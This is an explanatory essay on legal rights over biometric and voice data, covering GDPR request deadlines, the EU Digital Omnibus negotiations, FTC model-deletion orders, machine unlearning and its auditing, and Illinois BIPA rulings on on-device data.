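Article 12(3) requires organisations to answer requests for access, erasure or objection without undue delay, and within one month of receiving them at the latest. If the call centre receives the customer's erasure request on 3 March, it must answer by 3 April. It can take two further months, until 3 June, if the complexity or number of requests makes that necessary, but it must tell her so and give its reasons by 3 April. If it refuses the request, it must by the same date explain why and tell her that she can complain to the regulator or go to court.

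EU law moves a deadline that falls on a weekend or public holiday to the next working day. The call centre's deadline fell on Good Friday, 3 April 2026, so in a country that observes both Good Friday and Easter Monday it had until Tuesday 7 April.

The GDPR's one-month period for responding to requests does not apply to withdrawal of consent, so a company cannot use that month to keep comparing a person's voiceprints after they withdraw consent.

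Under Article 12(5), answers to requests are free, but a company may charge a reasonable fee or refuse if it can prove that a request is manifestly unfounded or excessive, in particular because the person keeps repeating it. If the company reasonably doubts the person's identity, it may ask for more information to confirm it.

### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to several of these rules in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the Digital Omnibus because it amends many digital laws at once. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* describes the stated aim as giving organisations greater legal certainty while leaving the core of the GDPR intact. According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a companion proposal that postponed deadlines in the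 AI Act has been in force since July 2026. The data protection part still needs the agreement of Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments.

The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, on which every right described above depends. Under its proposal, data that could identify someone would not necessarily have been personal for every company that held them. In February 2026 the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, opposed this in a joint opinion. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* quotes the Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, as warning that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". Member states agreed with this objection, and their first compromise text dropped both the new definition and a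 change to Article 22 that would have made automated decisions easier, according to *The Digital Omnibus*, an assessment by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups.

The Commission had also proposed letting companies rely on legitimate interest to develop and run AI. In March, Latvia argued that special rules for one technology risk undermining the GDPR's technological neutrality (comments collected in Council of the EU, *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B*, 2026). A draft of 21 May, written under Cyprus's presidency, deleted the clause (Truth on the Market, *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, 2026). The Council had been due to settle its position at the end of June, but Germany and seven other governments asked for more time. Ireland took over the presidency in July, and its draft of 3 September restored the clause (Tar, *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data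 rules in new digital package compromise*, 2026).

Germany also held up a vote in late September and proposed exempting certain companies, non-profit organisations and individuals from the GDPR, according to Stroebele Romero (2026) in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*. Observers thought the idea unrealistic. The Council announced its agreement on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Germany's main complaint was that the text protected trade secrets too weakly, so its vote was not a defence of the existing GDPR.

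### Objecting to AI training

Suppose the vendor keeps clips of calls to train the next version of its anger model, and a customer wants hers left out. The Commission and the Council would both name legitimate interest as a possible basis for this training, but they differ on her right to object. The Commission's version gave people an "unconditional right to object", according to William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Key GDPR Proposals* (2025). The Council's version, the new Article 88bis, refers to the existing right in Article 21.

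| | GDPR today | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate interest as a basis for AI training | Common but disputed | Named in the law | Named in the law |
| Must the person give grounds? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Can the company refuse? | Yes, on compelling grounds | No | Yes, on compelling grounds |
| Does the right cover training on another legal basis, such as a contract? | No | No | Yes, as Cornelißen reads it |

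The Council's text is weaker than the Commission's on the point that would matter most to this customer. She would again have to explain what is special about her situation, which is hard for someone who simply does not want her voice in a training set.

noyb's *AI* (2026), published by the Austrian privacy group that the lawyer Max Schrems chairs, argues that the Council's safeguards are empty because Articles 21 and 24 would apply without any reference to them. That is right for training based on legitimate interest. It overlooks training based on a contract, if Cornelißen is correct that the Council guarantees the right to object whatever the legal basis. Since people can already withdraw consent, the gain is small, but customers whose supplier claims to need their data for a contract would have a way to object that they lack now.

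A larger disagreement is over the balancing test, which normally requires a company relying on legitimate interest to weigh its own interests against those of the people concerned. noyb says the clause would assume the company wins, even against people who have never been its customers and for data they entered decades ago. Cornelißen thinks the test would still apply, because it is part of the legal basis the clause names. noyb's prediction would be nearly right if regulators and courts took the clause as a sign that legislators had already done the weighing. If a court insisted on a fresh assessment each time, the law would stay roughly as it is.

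Supporters want the clause because companies already train on this basis without knowing whether it will hold up. A rule in the GDPR itself would apply across the EU. Developers can also rarely ask everyone whose words or voice appear in a large dataset for permission. Aura Salla, one of the two members of Parliament in charge of the proposal, says that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data. noyb replies that few European companies have the data or capital to benefit, so most of the gain would go to large American ones. Spain wanted companies to keep justifying their use of real data, and Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected to a rule for a single technology.

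The clause would change less for biometric data than has been argued, because it supplies a legal basis under Article 6 but no exception under Article 9. The Council's separate clause on sensitive data left in models covers only data that a developer did not set out to collect. A vendor that deliberately gathered voiceprints to train a speaker-recognition model would still need explicit consent or another exception. The Council's new exception for biometric verification applies only where the person has sole control. The clause would make uses such as training an anger model on ordinary recordings easier.

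The Council's new rules on pseudonymised data, meaning data stripped of names and other direct identifiers, could matter more to callers. The Council kept the general definition of personal data, but pseudonymised data would not be personal for a third party that cannot identify the people behind them. If the vendor cut calls into clips, removed the customer numbers and sold the clips to an AI company, the buyer could argue that it owed the callers neither an opt-out nor erasure. That argument might fail because a voice can identify the speaker. Processors could not use it at all, because they would stay fully bound by the GDPR.

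### "Excessive" requests

The Commission also proposed to let companies refuse more requests under Article 12(5). A company could refuse a person's request to see the data it holds about them (an access request) if they were abusing the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. To show that a request of any kind was excessive, the company would need only reasonable grounds to believe that it was. The Council's position would also make unfounded or excessive access requests easier to refuse, though Cornelißen points out that the Council's announcement leaves open how much easier.

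The case for the change is that some people abuse access requests. They may hope a small firm will miss the deadline so they can claim compensation, or they may offer to drop a request in return for money. Searching years of emails and call recordings for one person's data is expensive, and under the present rule a company that suspects abuse has to prove it.

People have good reasons to ask for their data that have little to do with privacy. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a patient could demand a copy of his dental records without giving a reason, although he wanted them for a possible claim against the dentist. *Digitaler Omnibus*, a collection of reports by the German news site netzpolitik.org, notes that Uber drivers used access requests to defend their rights as workers. It also covers a European Trade Union Institute study that concluded the proposal would weaken employees'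 data protection rights.

People often need access to their biometric and emotional data before they can ask for its erasure. A caller who does not know that a company holds her voiceprint has no reason to ask for its deletion, and she may suspect that it does only because of a dispute with the company. Under the Commission's wording, the company could answer her access request by saying that she was preparing a lawsuit rather than protecting her data. A rule aimed at people who demand money to withdraw a request would address the abuse while burdening her less.

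### Where Parliament stands

Parliament has not yet adopted a position. Its industry and civil liberties committees are jointly responsible, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, and the two members leading the work disagree on the basics. Salla, a Finnish conservative, wants real deregulation, while Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian social democrat, says she will accept no compromises on data protection. Their draft report still leaned towards stronger safeguards, according to MLex's *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus*. Tar (2026) reported in June, in *Preserve privacy safeguards in Digital Omnibus, EU lawmakers say*, that a draft opinion from the internal market committee also sought to reverse some of the Commission's measures.

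Other members responded with more than 1,500 amendments. Over 1,000 of these concern the GDPR or the EU's rules for cookies and similar tracking, and noyb's *Ranking* (2026) grades them by whether they would strengthen or weaken privacy. Salla's European People's Party, the largest group in Parliament, scored as the most hostile to privacy, and only the social democrats, the Greens and the Left had clearly positive scores. The grades reflect a campaign group's judgement of what counts as privacy, but they suggest the final vote could differ greatly from the draft report.

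On 19 November 2026, a year after the Commission's proposal, a broad coalition urged legislators not to sacrifice citizens' rights for simplification. The French human rights league published the statement as *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026). Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and can begin negotiating a final text with the Council and the Commission only after that, so the one-month deadline, the conditional right to object and the company's burden of proof remain in force for now.

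## From 2019: orders to delete data and trained models

Under Article 17 of the GDPR, a customer can have her own voiceprint deleted. If a regulator finds that a company processed voiceprints unlawfully, it can order the company to delete everyone's voiceprints. Since 2019, some regulators have also ordered companies to destroy the software they built with the data.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was the first to order companies to delete data and trained models. The United States has no general federal law on biometric data, so the FTC relies mainly on its power to stop unfair or deceptive business practices, including broken promises about data. It also enforces the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which covers data that online services collect from children under 13. Most of its cases end in a settlement, which binds the company as an order.

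In December 2019 the FTC ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, to destroy the data of millions of Facebook users that it had obtained through a personality quiz, along with any algorithms derived from that data. The firm had already gone bankrupt, so the order had little practical effect. Everalbum was still in business when the FTC announced a settlement with it in January 2021.

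### Three FTC orders on faces and voices

Everalbum ran Ever, a photo storage app. According to the FTC, in 2017 the company added a feature that grouped pictures by the faces in them and turned it on by default. From May 2018 it let users in Illinois, Texas, Washington and the EU, which have biometric laws, choose whether to use the feature. Other users could not turn it off until April 2019, although Everalbum had been saying for nine months that it applied face recognition only to people who opted in. The company also combined millions of faces from users' photos with public image collections, trained face recognition software on them and sold the resulting service to businesses. It had promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, but kept them.

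The settlement required Everalbum to delete models as well as photographs. Haislmaier and Sudentas (2021) quote its definition, which included any model developed "in whole or in part" with users' biometric information. Under that wording, Everalbum would have to delete a model even if its training data contained only a few users' faces among millions of public ones. The FTC did not have to show how much those faces had improved the model, which would have been very hard to measure.

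Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, called the Everalbum order an "important course correction", according to JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication. Google had paid $170 million over children's data and Facebook $5 billion over its privacy controls, but both had kept the algorithms they developed with the data. Everalbum paid no fine, and losing its models probably did not hurt it badly, because they had become outdated during the FTC's investigation. The company, by then trading as Paravision, said that its newest model used no data from Ever's users.

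Two orders from 2023 used the remedy differently.

| | Everalbum (2021) | Amazon's Alexa (2023) | Rite Aid (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records to delete | Photos and videos of users who had deactivated their accounts; templates made without express consent | Inactive child accounts; certain voice recordings and location data | Photos and videos from the face recognition system, and data derived from them |
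| Models | Delete every model or algorithm developed with users' photos or videos | Do not train on the data covered by the order | Delete algorithms and other products developed with the images |
| Who must act | Everalbum | Amazon | Rite Aid, which must also tell third parties to delete |

In the case over Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, the US Department of Justice sued on the FTC's behalf, alleging that Amazon kept children's voice recordings indefinitely by default and sometimes failed to delete recordings when users asked. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million. The training ban applies to any "data product", which the FTC's *Amazon Proposed Stipulated Order* defines to include services improved with the data and predictions made from it. Amazon therefore can't use a recording covered by the ban to make Alexa understand children better or to guess something about a child.

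But the terms the FTC announced did not require Amazon to destroy speech models already trained on the recordings. A likely reason is that children's recordings were presumably a small part of Alexa's training data, while millions of households used Alexa. Applying the "in whole or in part" test, under which Everalbum had to delete its models, would have shut Alexa down for everyone. On the same day, the FTC did require Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company, to delete face templates and videos from before 2018, along with anything it had derived from the videos, including models.

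From 2012 to 2020, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid deployed face recognition in hundreds of shops to spot people it suspected of earlier thefts, without telling customers. Two outside companies helped it build a database of tens of thousands of images, many of them blurry. The FTC described thousands of false matches, after which employees followed customers, searched them or called the police. False matches were more likely in shops in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. The FTC objected mainly to the harm these errors caused, so a company can lose its data and algorithms even if it has broken no promise about deletion.

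Rite Aid had bought its technology from suppliers, so an order covering only its own computers would have left copies elsewhere. The company had 45 days to delete the photographs and videos, and 60 days to identify all recipients and instruct them to do the same, according to the HIPAA Journal. It also had to confirm its deletions to the FTC in writing, as the law firm Hogan Lovells explains. However, the third parties had not signed the settlement, so a supplier that refused to delete its copies would not have been violating it.

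The settlement also banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years and set conditions for any other biometric security system, including notifying the people it enrolled and deleting their data within five years. Rite Aid closed its last shops in 2025, before the ban expired. In 2024 the FTC also required the antivirus company Avast to delete its customers' browsing records and the products and algorithms derived from them.

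None of these orders gives an individual a right to demand anything. A Rite Aid customer whom an employee searched in 2015 had to wait until December 2023 for an order, which did not entitle her to proof that her picture had been deleted.

### Serco, World and Clearview

Regulators outside the United States have mostly ordered companies to delete records. In February 2024 the UK's ICO told Serco Leisure, which runs leisure centres, and several associated trusts to stop scanning employees' faces and fingerprints to record their attendance. More than 2,000 people at 38 sites had been clocking in this way. The ICO found that the employers had not shown why they needed biometric data when ID cards or fobs would do, and that staff had no clear way to refuse. Serco and the trusts had three months to destroy all the biometric data they were not legally required to keep.

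An attendance clock only compares a worker with a stored template, so deleting the templates is enough. Erasure is harder for World, a project that Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded. Its device, the Orb, photographs a person's irises and converts the images into a code, and the project issues a digital proof that the holder is a unique human. World has to check every new code against the earlier ones to stop people from enrolling twice, so a person whose code was completely erased could enrol again as someone new.

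In December 2024 the Bavarian data protection authority, which supervises World in the EU, ordered it to set up an erasure procedure that complies with the GDPR and to delete some data collected without a sufficient legal basis. World appealed. It had begun splitting each iris code into encrypted shares held by different organisations, and it wanted the court to decide whether data in that form are anonymous, because anonymous data need not be erased. No single holder can read a code, which supports World's case. However, the shares still allow the system to recognise someone who returns to an Orb, and that capability is what makes a template biometric data. In May 2025 the High Court in Kenya ordered World to delete the biometric data it had collected there within seven days, under the data protection commissioner's supervision. Later that year Thailand's regulator ordered it to delete the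 data of about 1.2 million people.

Clearview AI, a US company, collects photographs of faces from the internet and sells police forces a search engine for them. French, Greek and Italian regulators each fined it €20 million in 2022 and ordered it to delete the data of people in their countries. In May 2022 the UK regulator, the ICO, fined it more than £7.5 million and ordered it to delete UK residents' data. Clearview argues that UK data protection law does not cover what it does. A tribunal agreed in 2023, but the Upper Tribunal allowed the ICO's appeal in part in October 2025. The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge from 19 to 21 October 2026.

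The GDPR covers a company based elsewhere if its processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the territory. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the judges must decide whether Clearview itself monitors people, whether its processing relates to monitoring by its clients, and whether serving foreign governments takes that processing outside the law. Privacy International, a charity supporting the ICO, argues that a private company can't claim a state's immunity. It says Clearview loses the whole appeal if the court finds that Clearview does the monitoring itself, because the company claims no immunity for its own activities.

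*Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that Clearview also told the court that an order to delete data could end its business. The claim is somewhat plausible. To delete UK residents' data, Clearview must work out which faces are theirs, and a picture of a face seldom comes with an address. If it can't, full compliance could mean deleting every face that might belong to a UK resident, and doing so again whenever it collects new pictures. One country's order could then remove much of a worldwide database.

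Clearview's difficulty in separating UK residents from everyone else is weaker as a defence, because it arose from collecting the pictures without asking anyone. Excusing a company on this ground would reward those that gathered data least carefully. Everalbum also survived the loss of its models because it could train new ones on other data, whereas Clearview sells access to the photographs themselves and has no similar fallback.

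### Removing one caller from a model

The orders against Everalbum and Rite Aid covered everyone whose data had gone into a model, so the companies could delete the whole model. The problem is different if a single caller wants her recordings removed from the anger-detection model that the call centre's vendor has trained on millions of clips.

The exact solution is full retraining without her clips, at the cost of a whole training run for one request.

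In 2021 Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues published SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), an exact method that needs less computation. The developer divides the training data into shards and trains a separate small model on each. All the models vote to classify a new call. When someone asks for erasure, the developer removes her clips and retrains only the model that was trained on them.

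With 20 equal shards, one request means retraining on 5% of the data. The saving shrinks as requests accumulate, because they land in different shards. If there are *S* shards and *k* requests arrive at random, the expected number of shards to retrain is

$$S\left(1-\left(1-\frac{1}{S}\right)^{k}\right)$$

For 20 requests this gives 20 × (1 − 0.95²⁰), or about 12.8 shards, so the developer must retrain on 64% of the data.

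| Requests handled together | Shards to retrain, on average | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 5% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 23% |
| 20 | 12.8 | 64% |
| 60 | 19.1 | 95% |

Under the GDPR's one-month limit, a vendor can handle some requests together if this causes no undue delay. At 20 requests a month, sharding would save only about a third of the cost of full monthly retraining, and at 60 it would save almost nothing.

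The table also assumes that each person's data are in one shard. If the vendor had scattered ten clips from one caller at random, her deletion request alone would affect about eight shards. Storing all her clips in one shard avoids this, but the vendor must then keep a record of which clips are hers, and engineers often remove such records.

Slicing reduces the amount of retraining within a shard. The developer adds the shard's data in stages and saves a copy of the model before each one. If the caller's clips entered at the fourth of five stages, the developer restores the copy saved before that stage and repeats only the last two. Bourtoule and colleagues handled deletions 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on a dataset of shopping records and 2.45 times as fast on photographs of house numbers. On ImageNet, a large and varied collection of images, they were only 1.36 times as fast, and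 accuracy fell slightly.

Voting suits a model that chooses between labels such as "angry" and "neutral", but it suits recognition less well, because a recognition model outputs features that other software compares with stored templates. A retrained model generally produces features on a different scale, so the old templates no longer match. The call centre would have to enrol every customer again or compute new voiceprints from recordings it had kept. The need to erase one person's influence could therefore give the call centre a reason to keep everyone else's recordings.

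Approximate unlearning adjusts the finished model instead of retraining it. Training changes the weights to reduce the model's error on each example. One common method does the reverse for the examples to be forgotten, changing the weights to increase the error, and then trains briefly on the remaining data to restore lost performance. This can take minutes where retraining takes days, but the developer has to show that it worked.

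A strict definition compares the result with a model retrained without the person's data. Training involves chance, such as the order in which the examples come, so the comparison is between probabilities. For every set *T* of possible models,

$$e^{-\varepsilon}\le\frac{P(\text{unlearned model is in }T)}{P(\text{retrained model is in }T)}\le e^{\varepsilon}$$

If ε is 0, the two procedures are indistinguishable. If it is 0.1, any outcome is at most about 11% more likely under one than under the other. Chuan Guo and colleagues proved in 2020 that a fast update can meet such a guarantee for linear models, which weight and add up their inputs. For the deep networks that process faces and voices, developers usually have only test results, not a proof.

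### What the tests have found

The largest early test was a 2023 competition at the NeurIPS machine learning conference. Nearly 1,200 teams started from a model that estimated people's ages from photographs of their faces and tried to make it forget some of the photographs. The organisers scored the results against models retrained without those photographs. The best entries beat earlier methods, although the leading methods did not always do as well on other data. Age estimation is also an easier setting than face recognition, because the model never has to tell one person from another.

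*"Alexa, can you forget me?"*, a 2025 benchmark by Alkis Koudounas and colleagues, tested eight methods for removing particular speakers from models that understand spoken commands. The models were trained on four datasets in four languages. The methods differed greatly in how well they removed speakers and how much computation they needed, so a vendor that says it has "applied machine unlearning" tells its customers very little unless it also names the method and gives the results.

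Another 2025 study, by Kim and colleagues, showed that even perfect removal of people's data might not give them what they want. The study used a system that can imitate a voice from a few seconds of audio, even if the speaker was never in its training data. Retraining the system without a speaker therefore does not prevent it from imitating that speaker. The researchers instead trained the model to answer in random voices when prompted with the voice of a person it was meant to forget. Removal has the same limit in face recognition. A model that has never seen a particular woman can still compute her template from a photograph, so deleting her images from the training set won't make her unrecognisable.

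Research on language models, which is more extensive, gives further reason for caution. Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's general ability left an average of 21% of the target knowledge in place. The figure rose to 83% when they compressed the models by storing each weight in 4 bits, because unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding often returned them to their old values. Developers routinely compress models in this way to fit them on phones, so personal data that seemed to be erased from a model on the vendor's server might still be recoverable from the copy on a customer's device. Che and colleagues (2025) undid leading unlearning methods with no more than 16 steps of further training. These experiments tested the removal of facts and dangerous knowledge, so the percentages may not apply to voices, but the weakness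 does not seem specific to text.

### What an auditor can check

An inspector can fairly easily check whether a vendor has deleted records, either by searching its database for a customer number or by scanning a volunteer whose biometric template should be gone to see whether the system finds a match. The method is sound, though it may miss copies stored in forgotten places.

An inspector can confirm that a company no longer runs a model but cannot prove that no copy exists, so the FTC relies heavily on reporting and penalties. Everalbum's order imposed twenty years of compliance duties, according to the law firm Weil, and Rite Aid's chief executive had to certify compliance every year.

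Unlearning is even harder to verify. Anvith Thudi and colleagues showed in 2022 that a developer can reach the same weights, or nearly the same, with or without a given example in the training data. An auditor therefore can't tell from the weights alone whether the developer removed anything, and has to examine the training procedure and its logs.

The auditor can also run a membership test, which looks for signs that a model was trained on an example, such as unusually small errors. Suppose a test flags 20% of the clips a model was trained on and 5% of those it was not, and it flags none of ten clips from the caller. This suggests the model has forgotten her, but if it had not and the clips were independent, the test would still flag none about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Average results can also mislead. Jamie Hayes and colleagues found that attacks tuned to each example exposed much more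 than the standard tests, so a model may forget most people well but a few badly, probably including people with unusual voices.

### When a model itself holds personal data

Whether EU law can require a company to delete a trained model depends on whether the model contains personal data. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that large language models do not, since they store fragments of words and the statistical relations between them. On that view, a person can ask a company to correct or suppress an output, but the model contains no personal data to erase.

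The European Data Protection Board took a more cautious position in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the Irish regulator's request. It held that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood is insignificant that anyone could extract training data about a person from it or obtain such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. This assessment must consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use. Regulators judge each model separately, and a developer that claims anonymity needs documents to support it, including the results of test attacks on its own model.

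The Board gives the example of a generative model fine-tuned on someone's recordings to imitate their voice, which is not anonymous because its purpose is to produce personal data about that person. The vendor of the call centre's anger model has a reasonable case that its model is anonymous if the model returns only a number and tests can't recover any caller's clips. A speaker-recognition model falls between these two, and whether it is anonymous depends largely on how well attackers can tell whose voices it was trained on.

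The Board also said that when a developer has trained a model unlawfully, a regulator can impose a fine, temporarily restrict the processing, or order the developer to erase the unlawfully processed part of the dataset. Where that isn't possible, the regulator may order the erasure of the whole dataset or the model, if this is proportionate, and may take into account that the developer could retrain. The "in whole or in part" test in the Everalbum settlement includes no proportionality assessment. A European regulator facing the same facts might therefore let a company keep its model if unlawful photographs were a tiny share of the data, which the FTC's wording did not allow.

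If a model still holds personal data, unlawful training can make its later use unlawful too, and a company that buys the model has to make its own checks. But if the developer has truly anonymised the model, the GDPR does not apply to its operation, and the earlier violation does not make that operation unlawful. The developer can still be fined for the training, but critics can fairly say that the exemption lets developers train unlawfully first and anonymise the model afterwards. Without some such rule, however, even a harmless model would remain unlawful forever.

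The UK regulator published its expectations of generative AI developers on 8 October 2026. Jameson finds in *Mind the gap* that these expectations broadly match the Board's approach but differ in practical detail, in the documents they require and in how they treat special-category data.

### Protection in place of erasure

Special-category data can enter a training set by accident. Suppose the vendor trains its anger model on support calls, and some callers mention an illness. The recordings then contain health data, even though the vendor wanted only the callers' tone of voice. Without explicit consent or another exception in Article 9, the vendor is probably breaking the law, even if it tried to filter such calls out.

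The Digital Omnibus, which is still a proposal, would add an exception for data that enter AI training incidentally. The May 2026 draft from the Council of the European Union sets out what the vendor would have to do:

1. Take measures to avoid collecting special-category data in the first place.
2. Erase any that it nevertheless finds in its datasets or its model.
3. If erasure is impossible or would take manifestly disproportionate effort, prevent the data from being used to produce outputs and from reaching third parties.
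4. Check regularly that these measures work, and keep records of the results.

In the example, the vendor would have to delete the clips about illness from its training set, which takes little effort once it has found them. It could leave the model unchanged if removing what the model learned from the clips would require re-engineering it. The exception would not cover data that people type or speak into the finished system, or data that the developer needs for its purpose.

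The Council's stated reason is that the present rule could disproportionately hinder AI development because developers have limited ability to find and erase such data. The argument is strong for very large datasets, where no filter catches everything and a strict reading of Article 9 would make almost any model unlawful. The *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) welcomed the Council's decision to keep the exception. When the Council adopted its position in October, Ireland's trade minister, Helen McEntee, said the whole package aimed for simpler rules that keep "high standards for data privacy", according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Cornelißen reports that the October text keeps the same order of duties, with erasure first and protection only where erasure is technically impossible.

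Latvia also objected to this exception as a special rule for one technology, telling the Council of the EU that it could fragment the law. A hospital that stores stray sensitive data in an ordinary database would still have to delete them, while an AI developer with the same data in a model might not.

The group noyb has mainly criticised the neighbouring clause, Article 88bis on legitimate interest, which it calls "digital expropriation". If noyb is right about how courts would read the clause, it would also affect deletion. The Board's remedies, which go as far as erasing a model, apply when a developer has trained the model unlawfully. If the law treated most training as lawful, regulators would seldom consider whether to order a model's erasure, and people would more often have to rely on objecting to the use of their data.

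Under the exception for sensitive data, the duty to protect would be hardest to meet for models that run on customers' own machines. A vendor can filter the output of a model on its own servers, but it has no control over the filter if it sends each customer a copy of the weights. Whatever the model has memorised may then already be available to third parties, which the draft forbids, and the vendor might have to retrain the model after all.

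The more often a developer retrains, the less time it could rely on disproportionate effort. A vendor that releases a new anger model every six months will pay for the next training run anyway, and by then it should have removed the clips about illness from its data.

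## From 2021: data that stay on the user's device

Some recognition software runs entirely on the user's phone, and the company that wrote it never receives a biometric template. A regulator then has nothing to order the company to delete, and the user may be the only one who can erase her data. Since 2021, Illinois courts have had to decide whether such a company owes her any duties.

The dispute is over the meaning of a few words in BIPA. The duty to obtain a written release applies to a company that collects, captures or otherwise obtains biometric data. The other four duties in section 15, which include destroying the data and keeping them secure, apply only to a company "in possession" of them. The Act does not define any of these words.

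### Two cases against Apple

*Hazlitt v. Apple* concerned Apple's Photos app, which scans a user's pictures for faces and adds the people who appear often to an album. The plaintiffs alleged that the app stored its faceprints in a database in the device's memory, and that only Apple could open the database or turn the feature off. According to Biometric Update's *Court rules Apple possesses users' biometric data, privacy suit goes ahead*, Apple replied that users owned and controlled the memory holding the data, that only users knew whose faces were in their pictures, and that nothing in the complaint suggested Apple had kept a right to look at them.

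In 2021 a federal judge in southern Illinois let the possession claim proceed, on reasoning under which a company can possess data it has never received. If the allegations were true, Apple had "complete and exclusive control" of the data, because it decided which identifiers the app collected, what the app saved, whether it used them to identify people and how long it kept them.

The Appellate Court of Illinois reached the opposite result in *Barnett v. Apple Inc* in December 2022. Three users had sued over Touch ID and Face ID, which unlock Apple devices and approve purchases. Face ID projects more than 30,000 invisible dots onto a face to map its depth, turns the map into a mathematical representation, and stores that in a protected part of the device. The plaintiffs accepted that the representation stayed there, that Apple kept no copy, that the features were optional and that users could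 delete their data at any time. They argued that Apple still possessed the data because it owned the software and could update it remotely.

The judges thought that this argument "equates the product with the company". In their view, Apple supplied a tool, and the user captured her own face with it. They took "capture" to mean recording in a permanent file, and that file was on the user's device. They took "collect" to mean gathering data from many people into one place, but these data stayed in millions of separate places. Remote updates did not help the plaintiffs, who had not alleged that any update affected the two features.

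The Appellate Court distinguished *Hazlitt* partly because the plaintiffs there had alleged storage in Apple's own databases. This was probably a misreading, since later federal rulings describe those databases as being on users' devices, like the templates in *Barnett*. A clearer difference is that users in *Barnett* could refuse the feature and delete the data, while those in *Hazlitt* allegedly could not. So a company might still owe duties under BIPA if it gave users no choice.

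### From controlling software to controlling data

The court in *Bhavilai v. Microsoft* (2024) put less weight on choice. The plaintiff complained of face scanning in the photo app that came with Windows. She admitted that Microsoft's own hardware did not store her scan, but said Microsoft controlled the data because it designed, licensed and updated the software. A federal judge in northern Illinois dismissed the case, holding that controlling scanning software is different from controlling the scans. Selling a tool that someone can use to collect faces is also different from collecting them.

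A central allegation in a proposed class action against Samsung was that users could not stop the gallery app on their phones from making face templates. In the first dismissal, *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America Inc* (2024), the trial judge reasoned that possession depends on what the alleged possessor can do with the data, and that Samsung gains no access to a template when a user loses the ability to delete it.

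The judge drew on earlier cases that had depended on whether the company had access to the data. In *Jacobs v. Hanwha Techwin*, a court dismissed a claim against the maker of a face-recognition camera because the maker could not see the footage or data, which another company used. In *Heard v. Becton, Dickinson*, the plaintiffs lost at first because they had not explained how their data reached the manufacturer's systems. They then alleged that the company kept the data on its servers as well as on the device, and their claim went ahead.

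On 7 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit upheld the final dismissal of *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America*. Judge Lee, writing for the court, started from the ordinary meaning of the Act's words. The Illinois Supreme Court had interpreted "possession" in another statute as having control of a thing or holding it at one's disposal. In *Cothron*, the White Castle case, it had said that the verbs in the consent rule all mean to gain control. Both interpretations require a company to have some degree of control over the biometric data. The plaintiffs had alleged that Samsung controlled the phone and the app, but not that it could access, modify or use the templates.

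The court illustrated the test with a camera lucida, a drawing tool that uses a prism to make a person's image appear on paper so that an artist can trace it. If an artist draws lifelike portraits this way and keeps them in a portfolio, the tool has in a sense captured the sitters' faces, but its manufacturer controls neither the tool nor the portfolio. An artist might also use the tool only to draw fruit and flowers.

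The analogy works well for what happens after the sale, because a toolmaker cannot open the artist's portfolio and, on the facts alleged, Samsung could not open the templates. It works less well for how the templates were created, because an artist chooses each face, whereas the app allegedly measured every face in every saved picture whether or not the user wanted it to. The court conceded that the example might stretch BIPA beyond its limits and that modern phones are far more advanced than camera lucidas.

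A practical argument also supports the ruling. BIPA requires a company in possession of templates to destroy them on time. If Samsung had to check that each user's templates were gone, it might need access to the phones, and would then have to collect data it did not have. But Samsung could avoid this by writing an app that deleted old templates automatically, without reporting back to the company. It could also add an off switch.

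### What users cannot see

The plaintiffs mainly replied that users could not control the feature. Users owned their phones but only licensed the software, which they could not alter. They could avoid the templates only by not using the camera and gallery app. Samsung decided what the app collected, where it stored the results and who could access them. Samsung also stated in its privacy policy that it "may collect" biometrics.

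The court found that none of this was enough. A general statement that a company may collect biometric data does not show that it collected these templates, and nobody had forced the plaintiffs to photograph faces. The judges acknowledged that technology companies know far more than their customers about how their products work, but thought that patents and other public documents reveal a good deal and that plaintiffs must find enough in them to make their claim plausible.

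The best evidence of whether templates leave a phone is in the company's code and server records, which plaintiffs normally see only after a judge has let the case proceed. An engineer can record what a phone sends, but encryption usually hides the contents. A company that secretly uploaded templates might therefore win an early dismissal because plaintiffs lacked evidence of the uploads. But a rule that let every suit based on suspicion proceed would expose makers of purely local software to years of litigation.

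People who appear in someone else's photographs are in an even weaker position. A friend photographed at a party did not buy the phone, accept its licence or choose to have a template. The Samsung plaintiffs' proposed class was broad enough to include such people, but the control test applies to them in the same way as to the owner. If the user captures the data, as *Barnett* suggests, the friend's complaint is against the user. BIPA's definition of a private entity includes individuals, so on a literal reading a parent might need written releases from the guests at a child's birthday party. The rulings do not go that far, and a court would probably be reluctant to.

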